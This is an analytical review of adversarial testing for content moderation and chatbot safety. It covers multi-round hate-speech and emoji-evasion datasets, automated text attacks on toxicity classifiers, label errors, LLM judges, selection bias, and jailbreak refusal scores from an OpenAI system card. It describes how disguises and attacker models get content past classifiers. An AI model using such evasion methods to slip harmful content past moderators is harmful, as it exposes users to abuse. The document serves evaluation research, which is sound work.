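| 2 | 34.3% | 0.815 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 0.55 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| 4 | 27.7% | 0.52 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 76.0 |

The annotators' success rate fell by half even though they were gaining experience. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the classifiers improved while the entries became harder. The falling success rate supports the first claim, but the claim that entries became harder depends on how each classifier performed across several rounds.

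M4's scores fell steeply after the first round and then barely changed. But M4 had trained on other entries from round 1, and that round contained none of the edits that reversed the verdict. M1, which had trained on none of the four rounds, did worst on round 1, so the later rounds were easier for it. The annotators had written round 1 to exploit M1's weaknesses and later rounds to target its successors.

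M2 gives a better comparison, because rounds 2 to 4 all came after its training data. Its score fell from 66.1 on round 2 to 62.9 on round 3 and 60.9 on round 4. M3's score also fell slightly, from 77.0 on round 3 to 74.8 on round 4. A separate classifier trained only on round 4 scored 69.6 on that round's test set but 77.2 on round 3's. The entries probably became somewhat harder, but by much less than the drop from 92.0 to 76.0 suggests.

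The content became harder for people to judge even as annotators fooled the newest classifier less often. Agreement among the people checking the labels fell sharply between rounds 2 and 3. The share of hateful entries expressing implicit or subtle hostility rose from 15% to 24%, which probably explains part of the drop in agreement. Wrong labels might explain some of it too.

The classifiers also improved on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short examples that Vidgen and colleagues did not write to fool any of them. Accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4, although M2 did worse than M1 on harmless examples. M2 scored only 67% on those, compared with 91% on hateful ones. HateCheck was not a fully independent test, because the weaknesses listed for annotators in round 2 resembled those it examines.

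### What happened when the evasion changed

*HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) added three rounds to the series, covering hate expressed through emoji. Ten annotators produced 5,912 entries, half of them edits that reversed the correct label. The starting classifier, trained on all four earlier rounds, had an F1 score of 0.85 on the text rounds but only 0.49 on the emoji rounds. Its accuracy on the emoji rounds was 58.5%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

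The annotators' success rate rose by 35 percentage points, to more than 60%, when they switched to a new kind of evasion after four rounds on text. This was the largest increase in the seven-round series, and it took the rate above that of the first text round. The four text rounds had done little to prepare the classifier for the new evasion. The rate then fell by 24 points after one round of retraining and by only 1 more point after the next.

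Retraining on about 2,000 emoji entries raised F1 on the emoji rounds from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on the text rounds fell from 0.85 to 0.84. A single ability can't describe both results, because if emoji and text items measured the same ability, the text score should have risen too.

The starting classifier's score may have been low partly because annotators wrote many of the entries to fool it. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested on HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short statements based on earlier research and Twitter posts. The starting classifier correctly labeled 71.7% of the original emoji statements and 93.4% of matched versions without emoji. After the first retraining, it correctly labeled 88.7% and 92.5%. The starting classifier was therefore weak on emoji outside the adversarial entries too, and one round of retraining fixed most of that weakness.

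F1 on the emoji rounds was 0.76 after each of the two later retrainings, slightly below the score after the first. These three rounds covered only one kind of evasion, and another kind might have caused a similar jump, so the flat scores do not show that the classifier was close to its limit.

### Can synthetic attacks stand in for later rounds?

Each round of human writing takes time and money, so a generator that could predict the next round's attacks would help. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on human attacks from one round, added its imitations to a classifier's training data, and tested the classifier on later rounds it had not seen. They used Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech data and a similar collection for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another.

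The hate-speech classifier started with an AUC of 0.77 on round 4. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random hateful entry a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The better of two imitation methods raised the AUC to 0.79, but the standard error across three training runs was about 0.02, so the gain could be noise. The other method lowered the AUC to 0.76.

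The gains on inference were much larger. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 43.4% on the next round and from 29.4% to as much as 40.2% on the one after. The task had three possible answers, so the original classifier did no better than guessing on these rounds. People had already written the later rounds against other classifiers. Nobody asked annotators to attack the improved classifier, and new attacks might have found weaknesses that the imitations did not cover.

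The study also compared the imitations with TextFooler, an existing program that substitutes words. On the inference task, 96% of TextFooler's correctly labelled attacks fooled the original classifier, compared with 78% for the better imitation method. Yet adding TextFooler's output to the training data lowered accuracy on the next human round from 32.5% to 27.9%. This result concerns training rather than testing, but it is a reason not to assume that a test with a higher attack success rate is closer to future human attacks.

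### Twenty rounds

The longest of these experiments also concerned inference rather than moderation. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in which crowdworkers wrote statements about ten paragraphs. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked the labels.

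The researchers then trained models on each group's statements and compared them on about 1,000 questions that experts had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary statements gave the best results over the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. If the researchers had stopped after three or four rounds, they would have concluded that ordinary statements were better.

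Statements written against the changing model became more complex from round to round. Over the whole experiment they averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary statements, and had more complicated grammar. But workers fooled the changing model less and less often. As with Vidgen and colleagues' classifiers, the model seems to have improved faster than the workers could make their statements harder.

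The group with the unchanging model is closer to a moderation test with a fixed system. Its success rate stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds, and its statements became no more grammatically complex. One likely reason is that the workers saw the model's verdicts but got no analysis of what had failed in earlier rounds.

Even after 20 rounds, the best model reached only 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. The benefit also didn't extend to two existing inference tests with different material, where the models trained on the three groups' statements did about equally well, and no better than the model they started from.

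### When more rounds stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved a limit on what repeated rounds of testing and retraining can guarantee. In their basic model, developers train a classifier, annotators find its errors, and the developers train the next classifier on a mixture of the original data and all the errors found so far. The final system decides by majority vote among the classifiers.

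The proof makes generous assumptions. It requires that a perfect classifier exists within the family the developers are using, that every label is correct, and that there is no shortage of data. It also requires that the developers can always train a classifier whose error rate on the current mixture is at most ε, and that annotators find a representative sample of all the classifier's errors. Real annotators tend to find the errors that are easiest to think of, so results in practice should usually be less favourable.

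Under these assumptions, three rounds reduce the error rate from about ε to a constant times ε². An invented example with ε = 1% shows why, if the original data match the content that the system will face:

1. The first classifier is wrong on at most 1% of the content.
2. The second trains on a mixture that is half original data and half errors of the first. Its total error is at most 1%, so it can be wrong on at most 2% of either half. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 1% × 2% = 0.02% of the content.
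3. The third trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on at most 3% of each. It shares at most 1% × 3% = 0.03% with the first classifier and 2% × 3% = 0.06% with the second.
4. The majority is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11% of the content.

More rounds do not guarantee further improvement of this kind. Each new set of errors reduces the older sets' share of the mixture. With ten equal parts, a classifier could be wrong on 10% of one part and still have a total error of only 1%. It can therefore lose what earlier classifiers had learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers, the error in some cases never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds the developers run and however they weight the data.

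This is a worst case. With ε = 1%, ε²/8 is 0.00125%, far below the 0.11% in the example, so some further improvement is possible even when the limit applies. To test whether progress also stalls in less contrived conditions, the researchers simulated the procedure 100 times on an image-recognition dataset and 50 times on an inference dataset. They included only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so zero error was achievable. The majority vote's error still levelled off above zero on both datasets.

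Randomly labelled content can eventually make up a substantial part of the mixture if its share is larger than ε, because no classifier can learn to predict its labels. Shirali and colleagues also propose a more elaborate procedure that runs three rounds, treats the resulting majority vote as a single classifier, and repeats this twice more. It can reduce the error to a constant times ε³, but it needs nine rounds of data collection.

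The theorem is compatible with the steady gains that Wallace and colleagues found over 20 rounds. Their workers supplied a few hundred new examples at a time, whereas the proof assumes that every round reveals the full range of a classifier's errors. One round in the theorem might therefore correspond to many rounds in practice.

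## Are the harder inputs still correctly labelled?

A wrong label can make an easy input look hard. If a permitted post is labelled "violating", the test counts a miss whenever a moderation system correctly lets it through, so better systems score worse on such posts.

There are three ways an input can get past a moderator without revealing an error. The first is that the text no longer breaks the policy. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an automatic attack turned a complaint about the "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into praise for the "capable geeks" running it. A toxicity classifier correctly passed the new version.

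The text may be too garbled for anyone to understand, in which case it can't insult or defraud anyone. Raters need to judge this carefully, because a phrase that baffles them may be clear to the members of one forum.

The policy may also leave the correct label unclear. A rule against slurs might not cover whether members of a group may use a slur about themselves, so two careful judges could reach different verdicts.

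### Filtering 940,000 attacks

Zhu and colleagues ran 25 attack methods, 20 of them variants of one program, against three small toxicity classifiers to find out how often automatic attacks remove the violation from a text. Each method started with a toxic comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages or Twitter that a classifier had flagged, and changed characters or words until the classifier classified it as benign. Most methods limited how much a text could differ from the original. Together they produced 936,742 texts, which the researchers passed through four automatic filters. People checked a random sample of 200 texts at each stage.

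| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After a naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After a toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Three annotators judged toxicity and three judged naturalness, with a fourth person to settle disagreements. A text counted as natural if a person could plausibly have written it, even with the loose spelling common on internet forums.

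Nearly half of the raw texts were exact duplicates, so a raw count is a poor measure of how many weaknesses an attack has found. Only the last filter noticeably improved the labels. It kept texts that two models both classified as toxic: Mistral 7B, a small language model, and a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 3,200 human-labelled attacks. The share of toxic texts rose by about six percentage points, roughly twice the standard error for samples of this size, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

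The filter also removed many toxic texts. Human ratings from before and after filtering imply that roughly three-quarters of the 137,000 or so texts it removed were toxic, though the samples were too small for a precise estimate. Both models in the filter do much the same job as a moderation system, so they probably discarded toxic texts that are hard for moderation systems to detect. The filter may therefore have made the labels more accurate but the test easier.

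Zhu and colleagues then tested four moderation systems on part of the final set. They had not used these systems to produce the set, and all four are now several generations old. The table also gives the share of the original toxic comments that each system missed, where the researchers report it.

| Moderation system | Wikipedia originals missed | Wikipedia attacks missed | Twitter originals missed | Twitter attacks missed |
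|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | not given | 8.9% | not given | 7.3% |

The attacks transferred well to Detoxify and Llama Guard, but OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer of the Wikipedia attacks than of the original comments. The two groups are not closely matched, because the attacks started only from comments that one of the small classifiers had caught, and the toxicity filter then tended to keep the more obviously toxic results. The original comments include subtler ones that the service may have missed for other reasons.

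### The arithmetic of label errors

About 6% of the texts in the final set were still not toxic. How much this matters depends on the system under test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 inputs labelled violating in a test are in fact permitted, and a moderation system correctly passes 45 of those 50. The table compares two invented systems that differ only in how many real violations they miss.

| | System that misses 10% | System that misses 2% |
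|---|---|---|
| Real violations in the test | 950 | 950 |
| Real misses | 95 | 19 |
| Permitted inputs that count as misses | 45 | 45 |
| Apparent misses | 140 | 64 |
| Share of apparent misses that are label errors | 32% | 70% |

If *e* is the share of labels that are wrong, *s* the share of mislabelled inputs that the system passes, and *m* its real miss rate, then:

Share of apparent misses that are label errors = *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*m*)

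As *m* falls, the number of label errors stays the same, so they make up a larger share of the apparent miss rate. They also make improvements look smaller than they are. The second system misses one-fifth as many violations as the first, but the apparent miss rate falls by only a little over half, from 14.0% to 6.4%.

Testing a better moderation system therefore requires more accurate labels. To keep label errors below a tenth of the apparent misses, the share of inputs with wrong labels must stay below about 1.2% for the first system and about 0.25%, or one input in 400, for the second.

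The same arithmetic applies to the results for the four older systems. If each system passed every mislabelled text, label errors would explain at most 8% of Llama Guard's apparent misses on the Wikipedia attacks and at most 65% of NeMo Guardrails'. The true share for NeMo Guardrails is probably lower, because it also flagged many permitted texts. If it passed only 40% of the mislabelled texts, they would make up about a quarter of its apparent misses. Llama Guard's result is therefore solid evidence of a weakness, but the individual texts behind the NeMo Guardrails result need a closer look.

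### Which inputs should people check?

Human checks on generated attacks predate the current generation of language models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested commercial moderation services from Google, Baidu and Huawei in *MTTM*. They first read 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese, of which 1,476 were toxic. Annotators thought the writer had deliberately disguised the text in 121 of the toxic messages. The researchers sorted the disguises into 11 kinds and wrote a program to apply them to other toxic texts.

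This approach is called metamorphic testing. The tester assumes that a certain change to an input should not change the verdict, instead of asking a judge for the correct verdict on each new input. If the system flagged the original but passes the disguised version, that counts as an error. The most effective kind of disguise got 83.9% of abusive texts past Google's service.

The assumption that an altered input keeps its correct label fails when the alteration changes the meaning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which general-purpose attack programs changed the meaning in around 40% of cases. To check their own program, they had two annotators rate 1,100 generated sentences, 100 for each kind of disguise, on scales from 1 to 5. The sentences averaged 4.51 for whether they were toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might disguise a text that way. The annotators agreed closely,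 scoring 0.81 after correction for chance. They rated toxicity without seeing the original beside the disguised version, so it couldn't help them guess the meaning.

The researchers conclude that the test cases are toxic and realistic, which is probably true of most of them. But the average score of 4.51 could also come from about 88% of the sentences scoring 5 and the other 12% scoring 1, and 12% bad items would be more than enough to make the test unreliable for a good moderator.

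The sample also came from everything the program generated, rather than from the texts that got past a moderator. In the invented example above, reviewers who checked a random sample of the 1,000 inputs would find that 5% of the labels were wrong. If they checked only the apparent misses, they would find that 32% or 70% were wrong, depending on the system. People can read only a limited number of texts, so the apparent misses are the best place to start. Jian and colleagues did this by having annotators review rewrites that had got past a moderator.

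### When one model writes, labels and takes the test

Using a language model to check labels is cheap, and the cheapest arrangement uses the same model to write the posts, label them and act as the moderator being tested. Suppose the model doesn't classify a certain coded insult as hateful. It leaves the insult out when it writes violating posts, and if the insult appears in a post anyway, it labels the post as permitted. As the moderator, it then lets the post through, and the test records a correct verdict. The model's verdicts could match its labels on every item even if it would miss every use of that insult on a real platform. Such a test can reveal inconsistency, such as flagging a post once and passing it another time, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

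In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance, and requests concerning violence, crime and similar subjects. Six models, including GPT-4o mini itself, then judged the answers. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict to all its answers about regulated fields, in English and in five translations. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the same answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. No human labels settle which model was right, but if GPT-4o mini had been the only judge, its perfect consistency would have looked like reliability.

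Raw agreement can mislead for the same reason even when the verdicts vary a little. Another judge, Command A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time on these answers, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same verdict. The six judges were mostly more consistent on violence and crime, where the violations were more obvious.

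Having a panel of different models label the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, built a moderation test from public datasets and had DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o label it. If at least two of the three models agreed, their verdict became the label. People decided only the cases on which all three disagreed, which make up 30% of the finished test. If two models make the same error, it therefore becomes the label without anyone having to check it. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the systems tested, and it scored near the top at finding every violation in a post. It may well be one of the best moderators, but its score may also be higher because it helped set the labels.

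*Summarize, Judge, Refine* uses generated examples more safely, as training data only. One model summarises advertisements and the web pages they lead to, writes misleading and honest variations, labels those variations, and acts as the moderator. It was tested on about 2,000 real advertisements whose labels human specialists had corrected. For misleading advertisements, a version trained without real violations scored 93.6% on F1, compared with 93.7% for the version trained with them. The model's labels were therefore good enough to learn from. Bad training labels would have lowered the score on real advertisements, but there is no similar check on the labels in a generated test set.

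### Do model judges and people agree on implicit harm?

Current models' labels match human labels fairly well on overt hatred. When a text's meaning depends on context, the models sometimes flag text that people consider harmless and sometimes miss harm that people recognise.

Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini relabel thousands of texts that people had already labelled in an earlier study. It gave the same label 86.4% of the time. In 748 cases it labelled a text hateful when people had not, and in 270 it did the opposite. A judge with this tendency would label some texts hateful even after an attack had removed the hatred, which would raise the attack success rate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compared human and model labels on TikTok comments about immigrants, found something similar: the models tended to read a reference to immigrants into short or ambiguous comments.

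Other studies found disagreements between models and people. In *How Toxicity Classifiers and Large Language Models Respond to Ableism* (2024), the models of the time rated comments somewhat less toxic than disabled people did, especially when the prejudice was implicit. But their ratings of how ableist the comments were were generally close to those of disabled people, so the wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *are Compliments Bad Now?* reports significant differences between 141 people and seven models in how they rated workplace conversations for subtle sexism and in the reasons they gave. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), three large models showed only low to moderate agreement with people about how harmful a text was.

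Surface wording can sway model judges too. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), adding apologetic phrases shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Juries of several models agreed better with people, but the best jury was still sensitive to wording. This is a problem for a test that runs in rounds, because the generator repeatedly changes the wording and the procedure keeps whatever succeeds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with thousands of human labels on attacks against chatbots and found that many attacks have inflated success rates because they exploit the judge's errors.

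There is also a good case for using models as judges. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 a long, precise definition of each kind of harm. The three models disagreed about hate speech in 13.5 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 23.0 for three human annotators. For harassment, the figures were 37.9 and 43.4. The sample had only 392 conversations, so the gap is about four conversations for hate speech and two for harassment.

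The 91 cases in which most of the models disagreed with most of the people were more persuasive. Some annotators had picked a single category for a conversation when several applied. Others had flagged death threats with no identifiable target without working through the definition. People make more of these mistakes when a policy is long and changes often. However, three models can also agree because they learned the same mistake from similar data. Model judges can sensibly handle the overt cases, while people review the implicit ones and any case where a model's label seems to conflict with the policy's wording.

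### Hard permitted items

If a test contains only inputs labelled as violations, a system can get a perfect score by flagging everything, and wrong labels can make that strategy score better than a system that makes no mistakes. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a system that made no mistakes would allow the 50 permitted inputs and receive a miss rate of 5%, while a system that flagged everything would receive 0%.

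The remedy is to include permitted items that look like violations. Zhu and colleagues produced some by reversing their attacks, changing harmless comments until a classifier labelled them toxic. This was much harder to do properly, and only 4,193 of 102,667 raw texts (4.1%) passed the filters, compared with 28.3% of the toxic attacks. The last filter, which kept only texts that still seemed benign, removed about 90% of those that reached it.

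NeMo Guardrails had missed the fewest toxic attacks, but it wrongly flagged 60.3% of the permitted items derived from Wikipedia comments. Llama Guard had missed the most attacks and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of those items. The two systems therefore differed largely in how readily they flagged any odd-looking text.

Retraining also increased false alarms. Training a small classifier on the toxic attacks cut its miss rate on attacks from 75.0% to 14.6%, but raised its false alarm rate on the hard permitted items from 56.4% to 75.1%. Adding a balanced number of permitted items to the training data lowered the false alarm rate to 53.0% and raised the miss rate only to 16.3%. The first retrained classifier would have scored better on a test containing only violations.

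*Summarize, Judge, Refine* generates hard violations and hard permitted items from the same real advertisement. A hard violation might be a page that sells something different from what the advertisement promised, in a way that is easy to overlook. A hard permitted item might be a page that looks unrelated at first glance but delivers what the advertisement promised. Both versions share a brand, a subject and a style, so a moderator has to compare the advertisement's promise with the page to tell them apart.

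They address a real problem, since without training the model recognised only 52.4% of the honest advertisements in the test. After three rounds of training with generated items, it recognised 80.5%, while its recall on misleading ones fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. It is unclear how much of this change came from the generated items, because the researchers didn't run all three rounds without them. In the first round, the generated items raised recall on honest advertisements only from 73.1% to 73.6%.

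Another way to build such pairs is to rewrite only the words that make a real post a violation. *Disarming Strategic Text* describes a method in which several language models must agree on the violating words. A model then replaces those words with compliant ones, and a further check keeps only the rewrites whose label really changes. This works well for training data. When the pairs are used for testing, the system under test should not do that last check, because it would discard the permitted posts that it still wrongly flags, which are the ones the tester is looking for.

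### Disagreement that should stay in the data

Some inputs have no single correct label, although all of this assumes that they do. In the TikTok study, six annotators labelled a pilot set of 200 comments. They were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority considered not hostile to immigrants, but on only 30% of those it considered hostile. An expert who later relabelled 120 comments agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time on whether a comment referred to immigrants, and 88.3% of the time on the attitude it expressed.

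A more precise policy can settle part of this question. Dong and colleagues labelled each post under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a programming forum. An ordinary insult breaks the rules in a shopping review but not in the esports chat, so the correct label depends on both the post and the policy. People should check the labels for these cases, though, because the same panel of three models produced them, and one of the study's main findings was that models often fail to adjust their verdicts when the rules become more permissive.

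When careful raters still disagree after reading a clear policy, a majority vote hides their disagreement. A tester can instead record how the raters split and report disputed inputs separately. The invented figures below show why this matters for a test that runs in rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that all raters call violating | 150 | 100 |
| Of these, passed by the system | 15 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
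| Posts on which raters split | 50 | 100 |
| Of these, passed by the system | 30 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Pass rate if all 200 posts count as violating | 22.5% | 35% |

The overall rate rises by more than half only because the mix of posts has changed, while the system treats both kinds of post as before. Something like this could happen in practice, since agreement among Vidgen and colleagues' annotators fell sharply in their later rounds.

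Some split votes come from mistakes rather than legitimate disagreement. An annotator may have skipped part of the policy, for example, and a second reading will usually correct the error. Treating every disagreement as legitimate would also let an operator dismiss awkward misses as matters of opinion, particularly when the raters who see the harm belong to the group that the post attacks. The tester should therefore record how many annotators disagreed, who they were and why they disagreed.

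## Does the system's own part in making the test distort its score?

Even if every label is correct, a test can be unfair when the moderation system helped to produce the inputs. If the system's responses were used to find inputs it gets wrong, the test tends to make it look worse than its rivals. A test written by the system itself may leave out whatever it fails to recognise, which can make it look better than it is.

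### Selecting inputs by one system's mistakes

Suppose two moderation systems, A and B, judge the same 1,000 violating posts. Each misses 100, including 30 that both miss. The systems perform equally well on these posts, but a tester could use the results to build test sets on which they score very differently.

| Test set | Posts | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All violating posts | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
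| Posts that A missed | 100 | 0% | 70% |
| Posts that B missed | 100 | 70% | 0% |
| Posts that either missed | 170 | 41% | 41% |

A scores 0% because the tester chose only posts that A had missed. It would still score 0% if it had missed only five posts out of 1,000. B's score depends on how many mistakes the two systems share. If their mistakes were unrelated, B would miss about 10 of these posts. It missed 30, which suggests that some posts are hard for both systems.

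The set of posts that either system missed is fair to A and B but would favour a third system, because its mistakes weren't used to select the posts. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, it similarly removed from a public jailbreak test the examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. This lowers the scores of those models but shouldn't change their order, because each loses the same number of successes. A model from another company might have failed on some of the removed examples, in which case removing them would favour it.

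Selection also distorts the score when verdicts are partly random. Suppose A always misses 50 of the 1,000 posts and misses each of another 100 about half the time. In one run it misses about 100 posts, which become the new test. On a second run it misses the same 50 and about 25 of the others, so its score rises from 0% to about 25% although A has not changed. An operator who retrained A between the two runs might credit the retraining for the increase.

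More attempts make it more likely that a text will get past the system by chance. If a system misses a certain kind of post 5% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in 12 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A procedure that keeps any text that passes once will therefore keep many that passed by luck. Jian and colleagues choose strategies by their results on whole clusters of posts, which averages out some of the luck.

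When the tester selects from existing posts, they can correct for the selection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter, explains that plain accuracy is biased if some items were more likely to enter the test than others, and that weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection can remove the bias. In the example, the tester could keep all 100 posts that A missed and a random 90 of the 900 that it caught, then count each of those 90 ten times. B would miss 30 of A's misses and about 7 of the other 90 posts. Its weighted total would be about 30 + 70 = 100 misses in 1,000, the same as A's.

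The correction fails if the tester keeps only the posts that A missed, since the posts that A caught then have no chance of selection. It also can't turn a score on generated posts into a failure rate for live traffic without knowing how likely users are to write each post.

### Tests filtered against 18 models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the selection effect on 18 language models of the time. They worked with two tests of natural language inference and two of common-sense reasoning, and built harder versions by removing the examples that one model, the adversary, found easy:

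1. They trained the adversary on a small part of the training data.
2. They recorded the numbers with which the adversary represented each example internally.
3. They trained many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random portion of the training examples.
4. They removed every test example that a large enough share of the classifiers got right.
5. They repeated the last two steps until few easy examples were left.

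Each of the 18 models served as the adversary in turn. The researchers then scored separately trained copies of all 18 on each filtered test.

Stronger adversaries generally lowered the scores of all the models. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The remaining examples were therefore hard in general, not only for the adversary.

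Still, each test put the model used as its adversary at the greatest disadvantage. Almost every model ranked several places lower on the test filtered against it, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom. The scored copy of each model was trained separately from the adversary, so the disadvantage must come from the pretrained model they shared. A moderation company could see the same effect when it tests a new product on content that an older one missed, if both were built from the same pretrained model.

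The rankings of the other models also changed. On the inference tests, strong adversaries greatly distorted the order. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order depended on the adversary. Some of this is noise, because scores on the hardest version of MNLI were so close together that a few answers could move a model several places. Leaving the adversary out of a comparison is therefore not enough to make the ranking reliable.

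Filtering with stronger adversaries also left more examples that human annotators had disagreed on. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would not resolve the disputed labels.

Tests that people had written to fool a model showed similar signs. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on two rounds of inference examples written against it, while most other models scored about as well as random guessing. A model that had failed to learn the task would score near chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the examples were selected for the model's errors. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been targets for human writers.

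### GPT-6 Astra and attacks aimed at its predecessors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. The test measures a chatbot's own refusals, without the separate classifiers OpenAI adds in production, but it raises the same selection problem as a moderation test.

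| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest possible Astra score on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

OpenAI writes that the older models' low scores are expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, and that the scores do not represent performance on real traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees in a review titled *GPT-6 Astra*, noting that Astra gets to "move last". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, gives the cybersecurity figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning which models the prompts targeted, so its readers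 could not know that the comparison favoured Astra.

OpenAI's other refusal tests show much smaller gaps than the 88 points on the fixed set. On severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. On cybersecurity requests based on production chats, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Astra, with 98.3% against 97.0%. Neither test was built to measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so Astra may well be much more robust to them, but the fixed set doesn't show that ordinary users will see a similarly large improvement.

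Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, one whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This guards against a high score from a model that has learned only the patterns of familiar attackers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, for example, on attacks from GPT-Red, a language model built to attack other models, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red. That alone doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would handle a different attacker.

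The card gives only the combined score for the two halves, but that score sets a minimum for the held-out half. If Astra had refused every cybersecurity prompt from the familiar attackers, its combined score of 91.5% would mean that it refused 83.0% of the held-out prompts. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each category. All five are high, so Astra's resistance extends beyond the attackers in its training.

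However, the comparison with older models is still unfair on the held-out half, because its attacker was new to Astra but aimed at earlier GPT models. This half also doesn't measure how often Astra would refuse prompts from an attacker that had studied Astra's own weaknesses.

A second jailbreak test in the card provides better evidence on both points. Held-out attackers converse with the model under test and adjust their approach to its answers, so each model faces attacks adapted to it. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models here too, although Mowshowitz notes that its worst-case result was far from 100%. At least some of its advantage is therefore real, even if the fixed set probably exaggerates it.

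Adding a model from another company to the fixed set would be useful, since the attackers would not have targeted it and OpenAI would not have trained it against them. In an earlier review, *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called for companies to test each other's models, partly because a score is hard to judge without an outside comparison.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate comparable quantities. The second, measurement validity, is that the inputs and judge actually used must measure those quantities accurately.

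Two scores may not be comparable if one comes from a direct attack, developed on the system under test, and the other from a transfer attack, developed on another system. The posts that A missed are a direct attack on A but a transfer attack on B, so the scores of 0% and 70% measure different things. It would be fairer to run the same procedure separately against each system, as Jian and colleagues did. Another option is to use attacks developed on a system unrelated to either, since Phang and colleagues' results suggest that attacks developed on a relative of A or B would put that system at a disadvantage.

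A fair comparison of attacks also requires giving each the same number of attempts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older attack. But the new attack was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the older one on a single reply. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

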